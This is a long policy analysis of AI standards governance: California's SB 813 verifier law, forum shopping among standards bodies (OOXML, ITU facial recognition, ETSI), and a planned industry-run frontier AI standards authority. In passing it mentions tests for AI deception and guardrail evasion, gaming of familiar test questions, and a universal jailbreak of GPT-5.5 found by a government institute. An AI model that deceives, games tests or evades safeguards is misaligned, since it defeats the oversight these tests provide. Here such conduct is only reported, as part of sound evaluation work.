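California has gone further than Illinois in deciding who may call themselves an AI verifier, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", private auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by the start of 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law after that, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

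Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious. The attorney general would originally have designated private organisations to certify AI models, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have resembled the EU's presumption of conformity, except that the certifiers would have set the requirements themselves.

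A later version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version had a "minimum compliance standard" for meeting the law and an "advanced" standard for companies that wanted to do better. Legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards in August. The software trade association BSA welcomed this but still opposed the bill, arguing that a framework for verifiers in a single state was premature.

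Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a standard identified through the agency's process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A developer can show the audit to the court, and the victim can argue that the standard was too weak or the auditor careless. This is better than the original presumption, which victims would have struggled to rebut because they rarely have access to a developer's internal records. GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes the abandoned commission, so it is safer to read the statute itself.

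SB 813 could eventually give private standards official status in California, because the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify suitable ones. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are only among those the agency should consult "as appropriate". How much weight a Californian audit deserves therefore depends partly on who sat on these groups.

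The assessed company may pay its verifier, as with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also prepare procedures for suspending verifiers with conflicts of interest or poor records. It will need staff who can recognise bad audits, or it will learn about them only after something has gone wrong.

### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that policymakers should rely mainly on private consensus standards rather than on traditional regulation. They don't claim that standards are ideal. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, specific, quick to change and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict. Democratic accountability takes time, for example, and detailed rules go out of date. The economist Harold Demsetz called it the "nirvana" fallacy to reject an arrangement because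 it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with regulation as it exists, and prefer standards for four reasons:

- Companies can try competing standards and keep the ones that work.
- The people closest to the technology help to write them.
- Standards bodies can respond to changes faster than governments.
- A single standard can apply in many countries.

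Colorado's experience gives this argument some support. The state passed an AI law in 2024 and repealed it two years later without ever applying it, so a company that prepared early may have wasted much of its effort.

But the recent record of standards bodies is less favourable than Mueller and Yoo suggest. California enacted SB 53 only a year after Newsom vetoed a broader bill, while EN 18286 took 38 months. The comparison is unfair to standards bodies because SB 53 leaves out the technical detail that takes committees so long. Even so, a consensus procedure isn't reliably faster than a legislature. Standards also don't always work across borders. The European Commission, for example, declined to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act.

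Mueller and Yoo acknowledge several objections. Companies can ignore voluntary standards or choose the weakest. Industry can capture a committee, and many of the people affected can't afford to take part. A standards body may standardise a method too early or lose legitimacy by moving quickly. Countries may also use standards to compete with one another. Mueller and Yoo respond that good institutional design and government support can keep these problems manageable.

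The race to the bottom is the hardest of these to answer, because buyers often can't tell a lax scheme from a strict one, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seals. A government could fund poorer participants, check the standards and punish false claims, but the more of this it does, the less private the system becomes. Mueller and Yoo's argument is therefore strongest for formats and test methods, where engineers' knowledge matters most, and weaker for decisions about how much risk the public should accept. Under the FDA's programme, private experts still write the standards, which keeps the advantage Mueller and Yoo value, but a public agency decides which ones count and for what.

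### One hiring tool in three places

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and its markets are the EU, Texas and California. The company isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The table shows which documents would help it under the main AI law in each place.

| Place | Document | Legal benefit | Who decides a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity for quality management, once the rules on hiring tools apply in December 2027 | The national authority, then the courts |
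| Texas | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | A defence for violations that the company finds through internal review | The attorney general decides whether to sue, then a court rules |
| California | A standard identified under SB 813, with the agency's criteria due by January 2028 | An audit under the standard counts as relevant evidence in a case about harm | The court hearing the case |

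In the EU, EN 18286 wouldn't help the company answer a complaint that its training data were biased, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give it no presumption of conformity.

In Texas, the same ISO/IEC 42001 system would probably count as a recognised framework. It may suit the company better than the Generative AI Profile if the company's software only scores applicants and generates nothing. But the company may never need the defence, because the Texas law bans AI that somebody develops or uses with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and it says that a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, isn't enough by itself to prove intent. A tool that accidentally ranks older applicants lower might not violate this law, but it could still break federal employment law, under which the Texas defence doesn't apply.

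California has several other rules that could apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, but only for businesses that its privacy law covers. In September, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced further protections for workers. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made anti-bias testing relevant when an applicant claims that an automated system discriminated. These regulations name no standard, but the court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the company did about it. A recent test of the ranking software itself would therefore probably help the company more in a Californian discrimination claim than a management certificate would.

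## Recognising forum shopping

A company that wants its own method to become a standard can often choose between several bodies, and it has reason to prefer the one most favourable to it. Every standard needs a forum, so choosing one isn't wrong in itself. But it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the chosen body suited the work or only the sponsor, meaning the company, group or government that promotes the standard.

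### The most lenient body that users will believe

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes the choice of standards body as a three-stage game. The sponsor of a standard picks a body, knowing that some bodies care more about sponsors and others more about users. The body then studies the proposal and approves or rejects it, sometimes after asking for changes to the price or the design. Finally, users decide whether to adopt the standard.

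The sponsor's best choice is the most lenient body whose approval users will still believe. Approval from a stricter body would persuade more users but is harder to get, and users discount approval from a more lenient body because they know it approves proposals more easily.

How lenient a body the sponsor can choose depends on what users can see for themselves. In the version of the model in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005), a standard's value to users is the sum of its visible strength, its hidden quality, which only the body can discover, and any concessions from the sponsor, such as free use of its patents. Users adopt the standard if they expect the total to be positive. A sponsor with a visibly strong proposal can go to a friendly body and concede little, while one with a weaker proposal has to accept a stricter body and concede more. A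 friendly body's approval therefore does not prove that a standard is bad, since the sponsor may have had little need of a strict body.

### A simplified version with numbers

The following example is much simpler than Lerner and Tirole's model, and its numbers are invented. It leaves out concessions and visible strength, so only hidden quality matters.

Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from −3 to 1, and that users gain from a standard above zero and lose from one below it. The standards body can see the quality, but the sponsor and the users cannot. A body with leniency *b* approves anything above −*b*. A strict body, with *b* = 0, approves only the quarter of proposals that fall between 0 and 1.

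Approved proposals range from −*b* to 1, so their average quality is (1 − *b*)/2. Users adopt an approved standard if this average is at least zero, so they trust a body only if *b* is 1 or less. The sponsor picks the body with *b* = 1, which approves everything from −1 to 1, or 50% of proposals. This doubles the sponsor's chance of approval.

This leaves users worse off. A standard approved by the strict body is worth 0.5 to them on average, while one approved by the lenient body is worth zero on average, because half of the standards it approves are harmful.

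Now suppose a regulator gives a legal benefit worth 0.5, such as a defence in court, to anyone who meets any approved standard. Users adopt a standard if (1 − *b*)/2 + 0.5 is at least zero, so *b* can rise to 2.

| Body | Quality it approves | Share of proposals approved | Average quality | Approved standards that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (*b* = 0) | 0 to 1 | 25% | 0.5 | None |
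| Laxest believable (*b* = 1) | −1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | Half |
| Laxest believable with the legal benefit (*b* = 2) | −2 to 1 | 75% | −0.5 | Two-thirds |

The companies that adopt the standard still break even because the legal benefit makes up for its poor quality, but their customers get no such compensation.

All these numbers depend on users knowing how lenient each body is. If they mistook every official-looking body for the strict one, the sponsor could go to a body that approves everything, and average quality would fall to −1.

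### Laws that accept any "recognised" standard

A few state laws, such as the Texas AI law, accept any "recognized" framework. This makes every recognised body's approval more valuable, whether or not the body is strict, which helps lenient bodies survive. Legislators can avoid this by naming the frameworks they accept, or by requiring any alternative to be at least as demanding.

Reserving the legal benefit for strict bodies might not change where sponsors go. In the example, a sponsor has a 50% chance of approval from the lenient body and a 25% chance from the strict one. The sponsor would choose the strict body only if adoption with the legal benefit were worth more than twice as much to it as adoption without.

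Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive. But their basic model assumes that only the sponsor, the body and the users are involved, and that the users understand how friendly each body is. Neither assumption usually holds for an AI safety standard, so the case for leaving the choice to sponsors is weaker there than for a file format.

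### A test on nearly 60 standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies, including ISO, ITU and IEEE. Almost all the bodies worked in electronics, telecommunications or information technology. The study appeared as a working paper in 2005 and in a journal in 2007.

The study scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and being founded after 1995. A second score measured what the body demanded of sponsors. It rose if sponsors had to license their patents on reasonable terms or for free, and if they had to take disputes to the body's own adjudicators.

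As the model predicts, friendlier bodies demanded less. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others. None of the bodies with only corporate members required free licences, while 24% of the rest did. The model also predicts that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier bodies. Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of a technical field as a stand-in for attractiveness and found some support, but the difference was only borderline significant.

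The study compared bodies' rules as they stood in 2002 and didn't observe any sponsor choosing between them. It also measured concessions on patents, and a body that demands few of these might still be strict about safety. But the two features most consistently linked to few demands, a narrow special interest group and a purely corporate membership, are easy to look up for any AI consortium.

### Repeat proposals, second attempts and new bodies

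The simplest way to forum shop is to propose the same work to several standards bodies and continue with whichever responds best. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) lists forum shopping among the challenges for these bodies and notes that it sometimes leads to duplicated work. Work can also be duplicated simply because several bodies are interested in the same field. In July, for example, ITU (2026) announced a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, a subject likely to interest other bodies too. An overlap would suggest shopping only if the same sponsor had promoted the work in both places. ISO, IEC and ITU have pledged to cooperate on AI standards, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*, and regular contact between them could make repeat proposals easier to notice.

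A sponsor can also start with a demanding body and try an easier one after a rejection. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) analyses how sellers move down a "pecking order" of certifiers in this way. Certifiers may keep rejections secret, partly because applicants want to avoid the stigma. A buyer who sees only the final approval can't tell how many attempts came before it, so it is worth asking whether any other body has considered the text.

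If no existing body is sympathetic enough, the sponsor can found one. Nearly half of the bodies in Chiao and colleagues' sample were founded between 1996 and 2002. A new body may fill a real gap, as many internet consortia did, but its founders write the rules on who can join and vote.

### Office Open XML and ISO's fast track

A sponsor can also write a specification in a consortium and convert it into an ISO standard. The best-known dispute over this practice concerned Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. AI consortia can use similar routes.

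Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry consortium. Two Microsoft employees chaired the drafting committee, which also included people from Apple, Intel and the British Library. In December 2006, Ecma published the roughly 6,000-page standard and submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint technical committee for fast-track approval.

The national bodies rejected the draft at first. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), a transcription of ISO's file on the dispute, records that 53% of participating members voted in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Ecma then wrote 1,027 responses to the national bodies' comments, and delegates had five days in Geneva to deal with them. According to South Africa's national body, they discussed only 67. They settled the rest by a voting procedure they had adopted with no votes against. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, without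 a final text to read. ISO (2008) announced in April that the draft had passed, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes negative.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against OOXML. South Africa complained of a growing tendency to use the committee's procedures to "circumvent the consensus-building process", and of multinationals' influence over national bodies. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft said that the employee had broken company policy and that it had withdrawn the offer. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the project had followed the rules, and that it was up to national bodies to judge whether they had had enough time. NISO's *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008) reports that the appeals failed for lack of support. Officials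 from six developing countries, including Brazil and South Africa, then declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use.

The first vote shows that the fast track wasn't a formality. Its weakness was that national bodies received a finished text too long to examine properly. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the fast track, and a similar route for outside organisations' specifications, risk corporate capture because the scrutiny is less rigorous. Anyone who sees an ISO number on a consortium's AI specification should therefore check how long national bodies had to study it.

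### Facial recognition at the ITU

Governments and national industries are also stronger in some forums than in others. In December 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked ITU documents showing that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

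ITU appealed to the companies for two reasons, according to the Financial Times. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt its standards as policy, and China had agreed to supply many of these countries with infrastructure and surveillance technology. An expert on human rights and the internet told the newspaper that African states tend to accept what China and ITU propose because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves. The companies could therefore hope to shape the rules in their future markets without much opposition.

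The usual alternatives weren't neutral either. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* notes that European and North American companies participate heavily in the Internet Engineering Task Force, IEEE and 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards. A Western company that takes its work to one of these may also be choosing a forum where it has allies. Segal (2019) points out in *Cyber Week in Review* that the United States had blacklisted ZTE and Dahua over national security concerns. This may have made forums with strong American ties less appealing to them.

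It is also unclear how far the Chinese state directed these proposals. Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes Chinese AI standardisation as led by companies and guided by the state, which encourages the work early on and supervises it later. The companies had their own commercial reasons to choose ITU.

The most important consideration for a buyer or regulator is who was able to object. An ITU standard on facial recognition deserves less weight if privacy experts and the countries that will use the technology had no real part in writing it, whatever the sponsor's motive.

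### How much shopping in AI is documented

The facial recognition proposals are probably the best-documented case in AI, and even there the evidence for the motive is indirect. Most other references to the problem are warnings. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites avoiding "regulatory venue shopping" as one reason to bring countries' rules closer together, and Roberts and Ziosi say that overlapping institutions create opportunities for it. Neither describes a particular company that avoided a strict body.

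The lack of cases doesn't mean forum shopping is rare. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposed a standard or helped to draft it, and sponsors have no reason to record that they chose a body for its leniency.

Some behaviour that looks like forum shopping also has other explanations. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal bodies and did their governance work in faster-moving institutions. The interviewees attributed this absence to a lack of experience and incentive, since an AI model, unlike a telephone network, can work without an international standard. The companies may also prefer places where they face less opposition. Disputes between forums can also arise without a sponsor looking for an easy approval. For example, ISO and IEC turned down joint work with CEN and CENELEC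 in 2025 after the European bodies suspended their usual consensus process.

### Why Britain took its AI security code to ETSI

In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a voluntary code of practice for AI security and on its plan to turn the code into a global standard at ETSI. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

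Free access to ETSI's standards helps small companies, and speed is useful in a field where attacks change quickly. Industry's strong position in ETSI is a less reassuring reason to choose it, because a sponsor looking for a lenient body might say the same. That position may also be why the European Commission passed over ETSI for the AI Act standards. It is easier to defend for security requirements, since companies that run AI systems know a lot about how attackers get in and are usually harmed themselves when attacks succeed.

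DSIT reported that 80% of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question supported its approach and 11% opposed it. The figure is weak evidence of support for ETSI, because a single question covered the code, the global standard and the choice of forum. Some respondents wanted DSIT to work in other standards bodies. Even so, critics knew which forum the government had in mind before the work started there, and they could object publicly.

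The text also went through more than one review. After the consultation, DSIT added a principle on retiring AI systems and transferring ownership of models and data. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code and then, as Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, held a consultation and ballots on it through national standards organisations. Countries that had no part in writing the British code could therefore object before it became EN 304 223 in December 2025.

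According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the government had also promised to change its own code to match the eventual standard, so it was prepared to accept changes it didn't control. In January 2026 techUK reported that the update was due soon.

### Signs that separate shopping from a sound choice

The table lists questions that an outsider can often answer from public records or by asking the sponsor.

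| Question | Suggests shopping | Suggests a sound choice |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sponsor explain the choice? | It gave no reasons, or gave them only after criticism | It published reasons before the work began |
| Has another body rejected the text? | Yes, and the sponsor resubmitted it unchanged | No, or the sponsor revised it to meet the objections |
| Who would have had a say elsewhere? | Likely critics, whom the chosen body excludes | Much the same groups, or the sponsor consulted the others |
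| How much did the text change? | Hardly at all, despite serious comments | Reviewers obtained changes of substance |
| Did anyone more independent review it later? | No, but the sponsor presents it as widely accepted | Other countries or outside experts could reject it |

The strongest sign of forum shopping is that the sponsor submits a text unchanged after another body has rejected it, because the sponsor knew the objections and looked for people who wouldn't raise them. A membership friendly to the sponsor is weaker evidence, since specialists tend to join the same bodies as the companies that employ them.

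The British code does well on the first and last questions. The result for Office Open XML is more mixed. Ecma offered hundreds of changes in response to comments, and national bodies could reject the text, as they did at first. But the groups that might have shaped the format earlier had little chance to do so.

If the sponsor won't answer these questions, a buyer can still ask which other body could have done the work and what the sponsor would have found harder there. Sometimes the only difficulty would have been a two-year delay. If the main difficulty would have been a vote by hospitals or consumer groups, the buyer should look for evidence that someone else represented those groups.

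### What competition between bodies can improve

Sponsors can forum-shop only because several bodies issue standards, but merging them into one would have drawbacks. Roberts and Ziosi accept that spreading the work over many institutions can add flexibility and expertise. A second body also gives people with a good idea somewhere to go if a committee is slow or its leading members protect an older technology. For example, TCP/IP would have faced more obstacles if ISO had been the only place to develop network protocols.

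Having fewer bodies wouldn't necessarily make them stricter. Chiao and colleagues extended the model to a field with only a few bodies and found that the usual pattern, in which sponsor-friendly bodies demand fewer concessions, could reverse. A body known to favour sponsors might attract weak proposals and have to demand large concessions to make its approval believable. A body known to favour users might demand little, so as to win the strongest proposals. In their data, friendliness to sponsors and low demands were more closely linked where many bodies competed. A body's membership and voting rules may therefore be a better guide to how much it demands when it has many competitors.

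Competition works better for interoperability standards, where users soon notice a bad choice, than for safety standards. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies have less reason to agree on robust standards against harm to others unless outsiders pressure them. A new competitor in safety standards is as likely to offer an easier test as a better one.

### Dividing the work between formal and specialist bodies

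Roberts and Ziosi, who work at Oxford, propose that formal bodies such as ISO stop trying to standardise the newest parts of AI and concentrate on "trailing-edge" subjects, where practice has settled, especially how organisations should manage AI. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, such as methods for testing a new model, and the formal bodies would work with them as partners.

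For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to evaluate its model at set stages, keep records and act on the results. MLCommons could supply the benchmark and update it as models improve. Dividing the work clearly would give a sponsor fewer chances to play one body off against another.

Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first is for new organisations to replace the formal bodies, as happened with internet protocols. But governments already rely on the formal bodies, whose established certification processes can encourage companies to adopt a standard. The second is for the formal bodies to use their fast tracks more, which Roberts and Ziosi expect would weaken consensus and still be slower than a consortium.

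SC 42 already has liaisons with MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the formal bodies' relations with government AI institutes appeared weak. Their interviews focused on bias in large language models, so the proposal may fit some fields better than others. It seems better suited to security testing than to deciding how much bias is acceptable.

The partnership would also give the specialists a good deal of power. If an ISO standard referred to the latest version of a consortium's benchmark, the consortium could make the test easier without asking any national body. Its members might include the companies whose models have to pass. ISO could prevent this by citing a dated version and holding a vote before accepting a new one, though each vote would bring back some of the delay the partnership was meant to avoid.

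## Judging a standards body created by the companies it would cover

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable AI models, are planning a joint organisation that would set safety standards for such models. The organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, has issued nothing yet, so a reader can apply the checks only to the plan.

### From a federal watchdog to a private body

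In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Industry would pay most of the new body's costs. At first, developers would volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the US market. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis also wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

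Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal. AI companies had a practical reason to want clear rules. A month earlier, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

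The White House was interested too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report from 17 July that officials were reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead on their own.

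Little of this later plan is on the record. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the other details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The sources said the body would have no government oversight and would launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They also gave its tentative name and said a working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The evidence for the list of tasks is even weaker, because Stan attributes it to reports that followed The Information's story.

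By early December, the companies did not appear to have published a charter, budget or list of members, or named a chief executive. The three companies are confirmed to be working together. The body will probably have no government oversight, but this is unconfirmed. All the details could change before the launch.

### What the authority would do

The authority's standards would reportedly cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors qualify.

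Hassabis's proposal gives the best idea of what the tests might cover: dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safety guardrails, and signs of deception. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would first develop them with the companies, but later write some that the companies had never seen, because a developer can train a model to do well on familiar questions without making it safer. It is unclear whether the planned authority would run such tests itself or only specify how others should run them.

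The largest developers must already report serious incidents to California within 15 days, so a private reporting system would add most if it also covered near misses and shared them between developers. The work on auditors could have more effect, because Illinois will soon require audits of large developers without specifying whose auditing standards apply.

Nobody has said which other companies could join, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. The definition of a frontier model is also unsettled. Hassabis would define one by its scores on benchmarks that the standards body chooses, whereas California's law uses the amount of computing that went into training. Benchmarks measure ability more directly and would catch a powerful model trained with little computing. But whoever sets the threshold decides which competitors face the rules. Suppose the founders' models score 90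 on a test of hacking ability, an openly released rival scores 72 and a start-up's model scores 61. Engineers could probably defend a threshold of 75, which would cover only the founders, but also one of 70, which would add the open rival, or 60, which would add the start-up as well.

The division of work with the government is just as uncertain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. CAISI may have a new name, since the UK's AI Security Institute recently referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". Hassabis wanted the standards body to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. Some of those tests, such as ones on nuclear weapons, depend on classified information, so the government would have to keep control of them.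 Nobody has explained whether a developer would submit a model to both organisations, or what would happen if they disagreed.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an organisation with early access to every leading model would also become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, a problem that FINRA's examiners don't have.

### Why FINRA is a poor comparison without the SEC

FINRA is private, but its authority comes from Congress. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members if they registered with the SEC, and FINRA's predecessor registered the following year. An association has to represent its members fairly, use fair disciplinary procedures and avoid unnecessary burdens on competition.

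A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA, and more than 3,000 firms belong. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a proposal with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and approves it only if the rule is consistent with securities law. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself and remove its officers.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private organisation probably can't exercise that much power without government supervision. If Congress let a private AI authority block models without such supervision, a developer could make the same argument.

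As reported, the planned authority would have no basis in statute, no compulsory membership, no public approval of its rules and no legally backed sanctions. If a broker repeatedly misuses its customers' money, FINRA can expel it, and the broker can no longer deal with the public. If a member of the AI authority released a model that had failed a test of whether it would help novices make a biological weapon, the authority could criticise or expel the company, but the company could go on selling the model.

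Contracts could make up for some of this. Each member could deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it released a model that had failed. A company would also have to follow the authority's standards if it promised to do so in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. But these commitments would not bind a developer that never joined.

The small number of members is another weakness. If the three founders shared the costs equally, expelling one would cost the authority a third of its income. FINRA has many more members, so it can expel a broker without losing much of its income.

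FINRA sometimes fails despite its powers. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate a firm involved in Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the Council on Foreign Relations points to concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. An AI authority that copied FINRA's board but not its public supervisor would rely on the board alone.

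### The checks applied to the plan

The table treats the unnamed sources' account as correct.

| Check | Known | Unknown | Failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The companies have announced no rules for writing standards | Who would vote, whether drafts would be public and who could appeal | Transparency: outsiders have no text to comment on |
| Membership | Three competing developers are planning the body | Who else could join, who would sit on the board and how fees would work | Breadth: nobody from outside the industry has an announced role |
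| Uptake | The body has issued no standards | Whether developers such as Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies would follow them | Nothing yet |
| Recognition | No government would oversee the body | Whether states, courts or foreign governments would accept its standards | Legal standing: no public authority has recognised it |
| Choice of forum | The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight | Why they want a new body instead of using an existing one | Independent review: nobody outside would have to approve the standards |

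Some of these failures may be temporary. The companies could publish good rules on the day they launch the authority, and any new organisation starts with no one using its standards. The lack of public oversight is more serious because it is part of the reported plan.

The companies seem to have chosen this forum more as a fallback than as a way to get a friendlier judge, since they asked for a stricter arrangement and the administration didn't agree on one. The companies still had other options, such as proposing test methods to IEEE or MLCommons, which have broader memberships. They also belong to the Frontier Model Forum and should explain what a new body could do that the Forum can't. Whatever their reasons, a buyer has to give less weight to approval from a body that is friendly to its sponsors.

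### The case for going ahead

Supporters can point out that the formal bodies are too slow for this work. EN 18286 took 38 months, while Hassabis wants to revise the tests every few months. The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that the people competent to run such tests increasingly work for private companies. The tests also need a great deal of computing power. An organisation with industry funding could afford both the staff and the computing power.

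Their other argument is that no public regulator is coming soon. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September he published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The accord centres on independent audits and internal controls. Somebody has to write the criteria for those audits, and the planned authority could do it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

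Public bodies can already test models and write guidance, so the claim that there is no public alternative is only partly true. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way around all its safeguards) and published the result. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute also plans to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but isn't trying to impose requirements. The United States lacks a public body with general power to make developers comply, but a private authority wouldn't have that power either.

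Two of the founders say publicly that they want more than self-regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a federal agency that could block unsafe models, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. The authority is much easier to defend if it is a temporary measure until such laws exist. But it could also make those laws less likely, if legislators come to believe that the industry has solved the problem.

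Brookings, a research institute, recommended that governments avoid this by accepting the common standards framework that the chief executives proposed to world leaders at the G7 summit in June, but making the standards enforceable.

### Self-policing and barriers to rivals

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the companies police themselves. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies would be setting limits on their own products while investors pressed them to grow. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Steele's conclusion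 leaves room for the planned authority, but would limit it to work such as developing test methods.

Rivals worry more about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run competing companies and have as much to gain from weak rules as the founders might from burdensome ones.

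Testing costs can make standards favour large companies. Suppose a full set of tests costs $10 million per model. This is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year, but 5% for one that earns $200 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups but not a small company that built a frontier model, which is the company most likely to threaten the body's founders. Fees based on revenue would solve much of this problem.

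Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to cover fairly. Their developers can submit them for tests before release, but Hassabis also wants companies to fix critical weaknesses after release, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A standard that requires continuous control over a model would therefore exclude open models, whether or not they are dangerous. The authority could reduce this unfairness by applying stricter tests before release to models that nobody can withdraw, if it published its evidence for treating them differently. Hassabis proposed giving open-source representatives seats on the board, but the reports on the three companies' plan don't mention whether they would have any.

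### Antitrust risk

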